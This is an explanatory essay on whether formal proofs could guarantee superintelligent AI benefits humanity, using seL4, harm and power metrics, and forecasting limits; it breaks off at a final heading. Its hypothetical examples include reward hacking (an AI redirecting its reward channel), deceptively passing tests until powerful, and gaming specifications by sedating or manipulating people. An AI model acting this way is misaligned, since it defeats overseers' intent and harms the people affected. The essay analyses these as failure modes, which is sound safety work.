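# Formal verification and the long-term consequences of superintelligent AI for humanity

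## What a formal proof covers and what the dispute is about

Formal verification is the practice of proving, by checkable logical steps, that a mathematically described system meets a mathematically stated requirement. Engineers use it for microprocessor designs, compilers and the cores of operating systems. Some people who work on AI safety hope to use it to prove that a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, is good for humanity before anyone switches it on. Whether such a proof is possible depends heavily on what exactly it would have to show, and the people who argue over it often have different theorems in mind.

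An internet forum exchange about "Friendly" AI, an older name for AI that reliably benefits people, illustrates the disagreement. One commenter called it "wrong-headed" to expect that anybody could prove much of interest about the long-term consequences of superintelligent machines for humanity. The commenter wrote that this would be "planet-scale social science", and that programmers have a poor record of proving things even about complicated programs. Another participant replied, "The idea is to prove properties of actions, not consequences," and quoted "Knowability of FAI", which proposes proving something about the search by which an AI finds its actions, on the condition that its chips work. The critic considered this narrower aim just as intractable, because no machine intelligence project had ever done anything like it, proofs can be wrong, and extensive testing is more practical.

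The remark about social science applies only to proofs about the world, but the one about complicated programs applies to every proof about an AI, including the kind that the reply defends. An example of a finished proof about real software helps in judging either remark.

### The parts of a verification result

The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a machine-checked proof about a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. To their knowledge, it was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

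The proof starts from a mathematical description of the system, because logic applies to formulas rather than physical hardware. Klein and colleagues gave a large part of the C language an exact mathematical meaning, read the kernel's code into a theorem prover, and added a model of the machine and of the programs that run on top of the kernel. The model lets a user program change any memory it can access in any way, so the proof covers benign, buggy and malicious programs without having to predict what they will do. A model that allows everything the real system could do, and possibly more, is called an over-approximation. A proof about it also holds for the real system, because whatever the system does is one of the cases covered.

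The next part is the specification, a precise statement of the requirement. For seL4, it describes what each request to the kernel must accomplish, without detailing how. It is 4,900 lines long in the prover's language, about a third the length of the C program expressed in the same language.

The proof connects the two by a relation called refinement: everything the code can do, the specification allows. Write *s* for a state of the running code, σ for a state of the specification, and *R*(σ, *s*) for the claim that they correspond. Klein and colleagues had to show, for every possible step of the code, that

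*R*(σ, *s*) and *s* → *s*′ together imply that some σ′ exists with σ → σ′ and *R*(σ′, *s*′).

If the correspondence holds at the start and every step preserves it, it holds after any number of steps, so nobody needs to foresee which steps the machine will take. A property that stays true through every step of a process is called an invariant. The team spent most of its labour on invariants and proved more than 150 of them, including that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. People hope to use the same form of argument to prove that an AI will keep its goal each time it rewrites its own code.

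Finally, something has to check the proof. The seL4 proof scripts run to 200,000 lines, about 23 for every line of C, which is too much for any human reader to vouch for. The team used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts only steps its logic permits and can also export the proof for a separate, small program to check. The critic's worry that proofs can be wrong applies much less to proofs of this kind. The worry about complicated programs is harder to dismiss, because seL4 needed this much proof even though its designers deliberately kept it small. That is discouraging for anyone who wants to verify something the size of an AI.

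### What the proof of seL4 takes for granted

Every such result also has assumptions, and the developers of seL4 publish theirs. The current list, in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, contains the following:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, runs within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct.
- The code that manages caches and address translation is correct and does not disturb the kernel.
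- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, puts the kernel into a consistent initial state. This is the starting point from which the step-by-step argument runs.
- Devices that can write to memory directly are absent or do not misbehave.
- The developers have found all the conditions under which the kernel's own use of virtual memory is sound. Here the machine check does not force them to be complete, and they say so.
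- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model contains every channel through which information could flow. The developers know this to be false, since timing can reveal information and the model leaves timing out.

They also assume that higher-order logic is consistent and that the prover checked this proof correctly. They consider these a different kind of assumption and advise worried readers to focus on the assumptions listed above instead.

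The list of assumptions can be shortened, but never to nothing. In 2009 Klein and colleagues had to trust the compiler, the program that turns C into machine code; on some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output. But if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the theorem's predictions no longer hold. A designer can include some such faults in the model and prove that the system survives them. A 2005 mailing-list post, *Technical definitions of FAI*, proposed doing this for single bit flips in an AI.

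If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows a null pointer, and no malformed request from a program can subvert it. But NICTA (2009), the Australian research organisation behind the project, listed "secure" under "not implied" in its slides, because security needs its own definition and theorem. The team later proved that programs cannot alter or read data without permission, provided that whoever sets up the system assigns permissions correctly. The original proof shows that every request finishes, but not how long it takes. That required another proof, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports upper bounds on execution time for one type of processor. A verified kernel also does not correct errors in the programs it runs, such as a badly written autopilot.

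In all these cases, a proof cannot show that the specification captures what its writers intended. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* states that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Klein and colleagues concede to cynics that code proved correct has precisely the bugs of its specification. But they argue that the specification is easier to inspect because it is shorter and more abstract than the code, and that whole classes of error disappear.

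The record since then supports both the defence and the caution. The seL4 developers report no functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use. In that time they also found small defects in every class of code that the proof leaves out, including the boot code, and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers.

The word "verified" therefore means little on its own. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, sorts claims along two scales: how strong the proved property is, from "no division by 0" to full agreement with a specification, and how far the model is from the real world. A proof about an AI could fall anywhere on either scale. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute's programme for a provably friendly AI, makes an objection that concerns the second scale. It argues that even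 a provably friendly design would pick up errors when turned into working code, so the machine itself would have no proof. Refinement has largely answered that objection for a small kernel, but nobody has done the same for anything like a general AI.

### Outcome guarantees and agent guarantees

Every theorem described so far is a conditional guarantee, a proved statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, then this follows". Its practical worth has a simple lower bound. If the assumptions *A* imply the guaranteed property *G*, then

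P(*G*) ≥ P(*A*).

Someone who gives a proof's assumptions a 90 percent chance of being true should give the proven property at least a 90 percent chance of holding. The theorem doesn't establish whether the property holds if the assumptions are false. A proof about an AI could therefore be worth having without providing certainty. One defender of the idea in the forum discussion said that a 50 percent chance of success "would be awesome".

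What separates the two sides of the dispute is the content of *G*. An outcome guarantee is a proved statement about what happens in the world, such as humanity surviving for a given time. An agent guarantee is a proved statement about the AI itself, such as the criterion by which it chooses actions. Imagine a superintelligent AI that directs the world's medical research and may rewrite its own code. An agent guarantee for it might read:

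> If the processors execute instructions as their formal model describes, then at every step, even after rewriting itself, the AI takes the available action that scores highest on criterion *U* according to its current estimate of the action's effects.

An outcome guarantee for the same machine might read:

> If the processors execute instructions as their formal model describes, and the world responds to the AI's actions in a way that the world model *W* permits, then humanity survives the next hundred years with probability at least 0.99.

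A world model, *W*, is a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to what the system does. The agent theorem does not need *W*, because it covers only what happens inside the computer. It holds whether or not the AI's own estimates are accurate, so it would remain true even if the AI wrongly estimated that a new vaccine was harmless, distributed it, and killed millions. The outcome theorem can hold for an AI with a dreadful criterion, provided that *W* correctly describes a world in which the AI has no means of doing damage, so neither theorem implies the other.

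The two theorems also cover different lengths of time. The agent theorem has no end date because it rests on an invariant, as seL4's proof does. If each step and each rewriting preserves the criterion, the guarantee holds for any number of steps. The outcome theorem needs an end date, and *W* has to remain a true description of the world until then.

The outcome theorem's assumptions are hard to justify. Klein and colleagues could let user programs do anything because their specification concerned only the kernel's response. A proof that humanity survives cannot allow every possible future, since some include a nuclear war or a large asteroid impact. *W* must therefore rule some futures out, and each exclusion is a claim about the world that needs defending. The critic's phrase about planet-scale social science is directed at these claims. Supporters of the guaranteed safe AI framework, a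 research programme built around such models, accept that their guarantees would hold only relative to the model.

The hard part of the agent theorem is specifying *U*. Somebody must write the whole criterion in mathematical form, including how the AI identifies the things that matter in whatever it has learned about the world. If *U* captures what people want poorly, the proof guarantees that the AI will pursue *U* anyway. This is the same gap between specification and expectation that exists for an operating system, but far more depends on it.

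### Why testing alone does not settle the matter

The critic in the forum preferred tests to proofs, which is reasonable for most software. A test shows what a system did in the cases tried. If *n* independent trials, drawn from the same conditions as real use, all succeed, the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. For example, ten thousand trials without a failure give a bound of about 0.03 percent. The bound no longer applies when the conditions of use stop resembling those of the tests.

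A superintelligence would itself cause that change. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes a 2008 example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of Friendly AI. An AI has learned to value something that it recognises from smiling human faces. While it is weak, it can get more smiles only by making people happy, and it passes every test. Once it has built its own nanotechnology, it can tile the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, which fit the learned category equally well. The programmers never saw this behaviour because the AI had never had the power to carry it out. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that the example requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. His objection is strong if the AI fails to notice the difference, but weaker if the AI notices it and its criterion counts both. Intelligence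 helps a system distinguish things but does not by itself determine which of them it pursues. An agent guarantee would directly concern the AI's criterion.

Learning from trials has a second difficulty. Another participant in the forum discussions agreed that one observed failure teaches more than dozens of thought experiments, but said this changes when a failure has a significant chance of exterminating the human race.

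Proof is attractive here because it covers every case in the model, including those no one has tested. Some evidence suggests that this makes a practical difference. The seL4 developers cite a study of C compilers in which a testing tool called Csmith found errors in the middle stages of every compiler examined except CompCert, which has a correctness proof. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no case in which the early 2011 version of CompCert produced wrong code.

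The same developers still run hundreds of tests for every change to their kernel. They test the code that the proof assumes is correct and the configurations that it does not cover. They also test verified code to check whether the specification describes what they intended. For an AI, this last use of testing has the original problem, because whether *U* matches what people want matters most in situations that nobody can stage beforehand.

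## What a theorem about humanity's future would have to say

The sample outcome guarantee for the medical AI contained the words "humanity survives", which somebody must turn into mathematics before a proof assistant can work with them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a general form for such requirements. A policy is a rule that picks the AI's next action based on everything it has done and observed so far. The specification takes a policy and a world model and assigns them a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a certain disaster never happens. Proving the guarantee means proving that this number is high enough for the AI's policy.

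That leaves open which event the probability should be about. Someone who wants a proof that superintelligence will be good for humanity might mean that humanity survives, that humans keep the power to change course, or that the future is good by standards people would endorse on reflection. Each of these is harder to state precisely than the one before, and each could come true in ways that nobody would want.

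### Survival for a fixed number of years

The most modest version is that humanity does not go extinct within *T* years, with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk that people are willing to accept. Write *N*(*s*) for the number of living humans when the world is in state *s*, and *s*ₜ for the state in year *t*. The theorem would then read:

> For every probability distribution that the world model *W* allows under the AI's policy, P(*N*(*s*ₜ) > 0 for every year *t* up to *T*) ≥ 1 − ε.

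The hard term to define is *N*. A state of the world model might be a long list of physical quantities, and somebody has to specify which arrangements of them are living humans. If the definition requires today's human genome, descendants who have edited out hereditary diseases count as extinct. A definition loose enough to include them may also include frozen embryos or computer simulations of people. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a neural network to learn such a concept from examples, but then the theorem is about whatever the network has learned, which is the same problem as in the smiling faces example.

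Even a perfect definition of *N* permits some dreadful futures. The AI could keep a few thousand people sedated in a bunker, which might satisfy the theorem better than a free civilisation would, because sedated people don't build weapons. A plan that kills everyone in year *T* + 1 would also satisfy the theorem.

Making *T* very large to fix that last problem would require a very low yearly risk of extinction. If the chance of extinction is *h* in every year, humanity survives *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*. For this to be at least 1 − ε, *h* can be at most 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/*T*), which is close to ε/*T* when ε is small. For the same ε, a guarantee that is ten times longer therefore requires a yearly risk about ten times lower.

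| Length of the guarantee | Yearly risk that gives 99% survival | Survival if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | about 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 years | about 1 in 100,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 years | about 1 in 1 million | 0.005% |
| 1 million years | about 1 in 100 million | practically zero |

The annual extinction risk *h* includes every cause of extinction in the model, so the AI would have to protect people from asteroids and from each other as well as from itself. Errors in the world model also compound. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, a property proved relative to the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)^*n* over *n* steps. The two risks roughly add up. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 years needs *h* + δ to be about 1 in 100,000 per year, and very few people would claim that much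 confidence in a model of human affairs.

If the yearly risk *h* stays constant and above zero, the probability of surviving forever is zero, however small *h* is. A guarantee of permanent survival would need *h* to keep falling, and fast enough that the risks of all future years add up to a small number. For example, if *h* halved every century, a starting value of roughly 1 in 14,000 would be enough for a 99% chance of surviving forever. That starting value is much less demanding than the figure for a million years, but the theorem would also have to prove that *h* falls this way.

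Another option, suggested by Dalrymple and colleagues, is to deploy an AI for a limited time, after which it shuts down or goes into a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. Each proof is then easier because it covers a shorter period, and each new proof can use an updated world model. The risks still accumulate. If each of ten consecutive centuries has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is about 90%. A shutdown also would not stop a slow-acting pathogen that the AI released before the deadline.

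### Bad things that never happen and good things that eventually do

Computer scientists have a standard vocabulary for what the bunker lacks. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens. A liveness property stipulates that some good thing eventually happens. (Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, for the most important requirements of any kind.)

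Formally, *P* is a safety property if every history outside *P* has a finite beginning whose continuations all lie outside *P* too. Non-extinction is a safety property, assuming that nothing can recreate humans once the last person has died. *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that puts the whole history in *P*. "Somebody or something eventually finds a cure for cancer" is a liveness property, because the AI could still find the cure later, even after the last patient has died.

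A good future needs both a safety property and a liveness property. A safety property cannot require that something eventually happens, which is why an AI can satisfy it by keeping people sedated. A liveness property can require this, but it permits any finite amount of misery first. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) defines liveness properties as those that no finite stretch of history can refute. An AI that had promised eventual happiness would therefore not have broken its promise after ten thousand terrible years.

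Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be expressed as a safety property combined with a liveness property. Take any property *P*, and let *P̄* be the smallest safety property that contains it. Let *L* contain every history except those that are in *P̄* but not in *P*. Then *L* is a liveness property, and the histories in both *P̄* and *L* are exactly those in *P*. *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) contains a similar decomposition for systems that involve chance, which a theorem with "probability at least 1 − ε" would need. So anyone who can define a good future as a set of histories can split the definition into what must be prevented and what must be achieved.

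The safety and liveness parts of the theorem need different proofs. Safety proofs usually use invariants, like those in the proof of seL4. A liveness proof has to identify a quantity that keeps falling until the desired outcome happens and that cannot fall forever, such as the number of tasks left in a queue. No obvious quantity measures how far humanity is from flourishing.

In practice, people want the good thing by some date. The blog post *safety and liveness* gives the example of a message inviting a friend to brunch, which is useless if it arrives ten days later. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because once the date has passed, the failure is visible and final. "A cure for cancer exists by 2100" is strictly a safety property, even though an idle AI would violate it. A deadline makes the requirement testable, but someone has to choose the date, and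 a wrong one could push the AI to take risks to meet it.

### Humans keep the power to change course

A requirement that people stay in charge would rule out the bunker without anyone having to decide in advance what people should do with their power. But it is harder to express than survival. Whether people could change course depends on what would happen if they tried, and they may never try, so knowing what actually happens isn't enough to tell whether they could. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to refer to such hypothetical cases, but the word "power" still needs a definition.

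Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose one. They treat a goal as a set of states of the world that a person might want to reach. For each possible goal *g*, they calculate *C*(*g*), the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. A person's power, in bits, is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. (The exponent could be any number above 1; they consider 2 a natural choice.) Someone who can pick any one of *k* goals and be sure of attaining it has log₂ *k* bits, so a free choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different results that each have a one-half chance, gives 4 × ¼ = 1 and therefore zero bits. The square rewards reliability.

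Heitzig and Potham then combine individual power into a total for the population that gives the most weight to the people who have the least. Adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged, and no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who started out equally powerful. This prevents the AI from meeting the requirement by empowering a dictator. They prove that the formulas must take a particular form to satisfy several of their axioms, but they call it a working hypothesis that an AI guided by the result would be safe and useful.

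The definition requires a list of possible goals, a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal, and a world model with finitely many states, but it doesn't supply them. The list of goals could allow a perverse solution, because one of the axioms requires that power depend only on how many goals a person can attain and how reliably, not on which goals they are. If two parts of life don't affect each other, their bits add up. A binding yes-or-no vote on how the world is governed is then worth one bit, the same as expanding a wallpaper catalogue from 512 patterns to 1,024. A theorem that everyone keeps at least ten bits of power would hold in a world where people can choose among 1,024 wallpaper patterns but have no say in anything else.

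Heitzig and Potham want the AI to increase human power, whereas the theorem only sets a minimum, so their AI would count losing the vote as a loss of power. It would still accept that loss in exchange for a large enough catalogue of wallpaper. Someone could remove wallpaper from the list of goals, but then whoever compiles the list decides which choices matter. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from language models' general knowledge of human goals, in which case the training data would determine which choices matter.

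The model of human behaviour offers another loophole. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, notes that the AI has an incentive to make people act more rationally, since rational people attain more goals. Good schools would have this effect, but the AI might achieve it faster by putting a drug in the water supply.

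### Standards that people would endorse on reflection

The most ambitious candidate theorem is that the future is good by standards people would endorse on reflection. Almost every word of this needs a definition. "People" could mean everyone alive today, everyone alive when the judgement is made, or everyone who will ever live. "Reflection" needs a specified length, a supply of information, and a rule about who may argue with whom. People may still disagree however long they reflect, in which case the theorem would also have to specify a voting rule for combining their judgements.

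Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a specification could include such a standard as a hypothetical variable for how "a group of wise humans" would judge an outcome. The world model would then have to contain those wise humans and predict their verdict on situations that no human has ever seen. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 (none at all) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context), and they don't claim to know how to write one at level 7. Learning the standard from human behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because even unlimited data of most kinds would fit several different sets of preferences equally well.

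If the theorem defines a good future by human standards, an AI could satisfy it by manipulating the people who set them. When the standards are those of whoever is alive at the time, the AI can raise a generation that approves of everything it does. Fixing the standards of today's population avoids this but binds people ten thousand years from now to the moral opinions of the 2020s. A hypothetical panel reflecting under ideal conditions seems safer than both, but somebody has to define the conditions, and a superintelligence that chose the order in which the panel heard the arguments could probably determine the verdict.

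### Formal definitions of harm

A specification could avoid the question of what is good by requiring only that the AI never harm anyone. Similarly, the survival theorem would no longer have to cover asteroids if it required only that the AI not cause humanity's extinction. Both versions depend on a definition of causation, which researchers have studied formally. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a situation with a set of variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. They build a definition of harm on Halpern's earlier definition of causation.

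The obvious test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. This test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so by this test the heart attack did not cause his death. Halpern's definition allows some facts to stay as they actually were while the supposed cause changes. If the cannonball still does not kill Batman and the heart attack is removed, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. This matters for AI because, by the simpler test, a military drone that bombed a refugee camp did not cause the deaths there if rebels were about to massacre everyone in it.

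To get from causation to harm, Beckers and colleagues add a measure *u* of how well off the person is and a baseline *d*, which they call the default utility. An action *x* that leads to outcome *o* harms the person if

*u*(*o*) < *d*, and doing *x* instead of some alternative caused *o* instead of an outcome *o*′ with *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o*′).

The baseline *d* separates harming from failing to help. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he could have been. But Robin had no claim to the clubs, so *d* is his life without them, and Batman has not harmed him. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where *d* includes the tip, but perhaps not in Europe. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing *d*. They see this as a strength because people who disagree about a case can see where they disagree.

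It is sensible for a court to leave the baseline for harm open, since the parties can argue about it afterwards, but a theorem needs a baseline before anyone can start on the proof, and the choice affects the results. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action as their baseline instead of a default utility. Consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the others, of whom half die. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both save 80% of patients. If the default action is to leave patients untreated, the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10%. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, take being cured as the default, compare all the options with each other, and get 16% for the first treatment and 20% for the second. They object that if the default is no treatment, a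 doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that a stricter variant of the *Quantifying Harm* definition is essentially their own, with the worst result over all default actions and a cut-off added.

*Quantifying Harm* also extends the definition from one person to a society. It adds up the harm to each individual, with a penalty if some identifiable group suffers much more than the average. This handles a classic problem for theories that only add up welfare, which imply that a hospital should kill a healthy passer-by if his organs would save five patients. If the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health, taking the organs harms the passer-by and leaving him alone harms no one, so the hospital should leave him alone.

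The definition is hard to apply when everything changes at once. Suppose the medical AI discovers how to stop ageing. With the default from the hospital case, it could keep the discovery to itself and let billions of people die of old age without, by this definition, harming any of them. If the default is a life without ageing, every death from old age counts as a harm, including those that happen while the AI is still building the first clinics. Neither default looks right, and people don't yet have ordinary expectations about a world without ageing that could determine the default, as they did in the waiter's case.

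People who are not yet born pose a worse difficulty. The calculation starts from a fixed list of individuals, each with a baseline, but a change on this scale affects who meets whom and which children they have. If every alternative policy would have led to different children, the people alive in two hundred years would not have existed under any of the alternatives, so they have no better life of their own to compare with. Unless somebody assigns a value to never having existed, the AI could give all of them wretched lives without causing harm under the definition. The groups that deserve special protection also have to be listed in advance, and some of the groups such a society would mistreat may not exist today.

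### A theorem that holds and does not help

In all of these candidates, the specification may not state what its writers meant. Yudkowsky's 2005 post *Technical definitions of FAI* gives an example based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that chooses its actions to maximise reward. In the example, a version of AIXI can run on real hardware and improve its own code, and there is a proof that it will always keep the aim "maximise the reward channel". Its builders have attached a green button, which they think of as the reward channel. The AI alters the channel so that it refers to an internal counter, which is much easier to increase. The counter still fits the formal definition of "reward channel", so the AI obeys the theorem, but in Yudkowsky's words, "you would have proved something unhelpful".

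He added that the outcome would be no better if the definition worked as intended. An AI that really cared about the button would rearrange everything within its reach to keep the reward coming, with no concern for human lives.

An outcome guarantee can fail in the same way as the agent guarantee in this example if it uses a word like "human" or "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A formal proxy for harm may match human judgement in every ordinary situation but stop matching it under a powerful optimiser, as the smiling faces stopped matching human happiness. In response, Yudkowsky looked for a way to check the formal aim against its programmers' intentions, but he had not worked one out.

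### The case for proving something narrower

One reply is that the theorem doesn't need to capture everything people care about. On this view, a proof that covered only non-extinction would be well worth having, because nobody can undo extinction, while survivors of a bad decade may still be able to improve things. Dalrymple and colleagues see value in narrow and partial results, and some of their examples are far more modest than human survival and don't require a definition of humanity. One is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Another, for automated medical research, is a limit on how dangerous the molecules that the AI identifies may be.

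A narrow requirement also depends less on its exact wording. Dalrymple and colleagues insist that specifications have an upper bound, so that an AI can satisfy them completely and has no reason to push further. An AI told to maximise the number of living humans is never finished and will eventually exploit any flaw in the definition of "human". An AI that must keep the risk of extinction below 1% can meet the requirement and turn to its other work, though it will still prefer the bunker if that makes the other work easier.

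The value of the narrow theorem depends on how much of the danger is extinction. Humanity survives in every good future, so a high probability of a good future requires a high probability of survival, but survival is far from sufficient. Suppose that without any proof there is a 15% chance of extinction and a 5% chance that humanity survives in a state that everyone would regret. Cutting the chance of extinction to 1% lowers the total chance of a bad outcome from 20% to 6%, as long as the extra surviving futures are decent. If the AI avoids extinction by locking people up, the total stays at 20%. A proof of survival is therefore much more valuable when combined with some protection of human power, even a crude one.

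The reply is convincing about the specification but less so about the proof. Even if the requirement of non-extinction can be stated briefly, proving it requires a model of everything that could kill everyone, whereas a proof about the DNA synthesiser requires a model of one machine and a list of sequences.

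## Whether a society can be modelled well enough for a proof

The forum critic's phrase "planet-scale social science" is shorthand for a practical argument against outcome guarantees. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. To prove that humanity will survive or flourish, somebody needs a model that covers every causal path from the AI's actions to that outcome.
2. No such model of human society exists.
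3. Nobody can measure the present state of society accurately enough to give the model a starting point.
4. A superintelligence would change how society works, so a model based on past experience would no longer fit.

If all four premises are true, nobody can prove an outcome guarantee for humanity today, but it doesn't follow that nobody ever could. In 1900 nobody could forecast the weather with a mathematical model, and now every national weather service does. To show that an outcome guarantee is impossible, the critic would need the stronger premise that no adequate model could exist, which takes a different kind of evidence. But the critic may not need to show that much, because a model that isn't ready before somebody switches on a superintelligence would be almost as bad as no model at all.

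### Covering every causal path

A model can cover a causal path without describing it, as the seL4 proof covers malicious programs that nobody has written yet. The premise about causal paths is therefore true only if "covers" does not mean "predicts".

Even when only software is involved, it is hard to cover everything relevant if the requirement concerns damage to other systems. One programmer who commented on the debate gave the example of proving that a program will never send a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The proof would need the code of that server and of every other machine the program might contact. A researcher could at least copy the server exactly and run it again, which is impossible with a patient or a parliament.

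### Evidence that no such model exists

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification would not give strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. The first limitation he describes is that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about something in the physical world is about an approximation of it. He expects these approximations to be rough and to hold only for short periods. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool called PropCheck, which according to Dickson guaranteed that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but did not guarantee anything about the landing itself.

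*Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars*, the original account by Hupcey and Campbell, describes an even narrower proof. The engineers used PropCheck on the electronics of one navigation system, whose image processing ran on a programmable chip. During the descent, this system compared camera images with stored pictures of the terrain and could order a course correction if they did not match. PropCheck searched all the states the design could reach, including those that simulated tests might miss, but it did not cover the retrorockets or the Martian wind. This account supports Dickson's point better than his own version does. Hupcey and Campbell write for Siemens, which sells the tool, and their title overstates what such a proof can show.

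Dickson also cites an analysis of Mars missions, about half of which had failed, with software responsible for roughly a fifth of the risk. On these figures, perfect software would raise the success rate from 50% to 60%.

The second limitation Dickson describes is that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. He argues that to predict precisely what a new virus would do to people, somebody would have to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single "minimal" cell, which had two billion atoms and was much simpler than a human cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Dickson thinks that modelling the effects of a chatbot's answers may be harder still. Somebody might post an answer online or put it in a political speech, so the modeller doesn't know whose minds to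 include.

These examples are good evidence that no detailed model exists, but weaker evidence that a proof needs one. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that he has attacked a more ambitious proposal than theirs. Regulators approve medicines without simulating patients, although clinical trials give them an estimate rather than a proof.

The examples also reflect the technology of their time. The cell simulation shows what computers could do in 2022, which has little bearing on what they could do in 2050. Dickson himself limits his conclusion to the near term, arguing that such models will not arrive in time. He expects substantial help from AI with them to come only from a superintelligence, if at all, which would be too late.

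### How errors in the starting state grow

Dickson's third limitation is that a model needs data about the present before it can predict the future. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain, about one-millionth of the whole, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a complete brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes. A model of society might not need data on individual brains, just as economists forecast inflation without it. But anything the modeller leaves out or measures badly becomes an error in the starting state, and the accuracy of the predictions depends heavily on how fast that error grows.

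In some systems it grows exponentially. Physicists call a system chaotic if two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different futures. Write δ₀ for the initial error and λ for the rate of growth, known as the Lyapunov exponent. After a time *t*, the error is about δ₀e^(λ*t*). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest that anyone will tolerate, Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λ*T*) = Δ and solving for *T* gives the horizon of the forecast:

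*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

*Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* notes that the forecast horizon depends only weakly on the initial error. The dependence is logarithmic, so better measurement extends the forecast very little. If errors double every two days, a measurement a thousand times better adds about 20 days, because errors take ten doublings to grow a thousandfold. Adding a whole year would require a measurement about 10⁵⁵ times better, a number larger than the number of atoms in the Earth. If errors grow slowly, however, the same improvement in measurement extends the forecast much further.

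| Time in which errors double | Gain from measuring 1,000 times better | Improvement needed to gain 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | about 20 days | about 10^5,500 times |
| 1 year | about 10 years | about 10^30 times |
| 10 years | about 100 years | about 1,000 times |
| 50 years | about 500 years | 4 times |

If society resembled the top row, this would be the best available argument that no adequate detailed model could ever exist, because no instrument could supply its starting state. People usually compare society to the weather, which forecasters have long believed can be predicted only about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

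Vonich and Hakim also challenge the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until its forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days. So there are starting states from which a model can follow the weather for a month. But Vonich and Hakim found them by using the weather they were trying to predict, and they leave open whether anybody could find them in time for a real forecast. When they put the same starting states into a different weather model, the error fell by 21% at most, which suggests that some of the adjustments had only compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes.

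Nobody has shown that society follows the horizon equation. Even for physical systems, *Predictability* calls it "too naive to be of actual relevance" in realistic cases. The exponent is a time average of fluctuating growth rates, and it describes infinitesimal errors, whereas real errors have a definite size. Engineers have tried the equation on electricity supply and demand, with mixed results. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026) reports an exponent for one rooftop solar installation so close to zero that the installation's output should be predictable almost indefinitely. The survey questions this estimate because the output mostly follows the regular cycle of the sun and is hardly chaotic.

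For a whole society, it isn't even clear what we would measure the distance between to calculate the "error". Some errors surely grow, as when an unforeseen assassination starts a war, but others die out. If a model wrongly predicts which of two bakeries will go bankrupt, the town will probably eat about the same amount of bread either way.

### How well researchers predict individual lives

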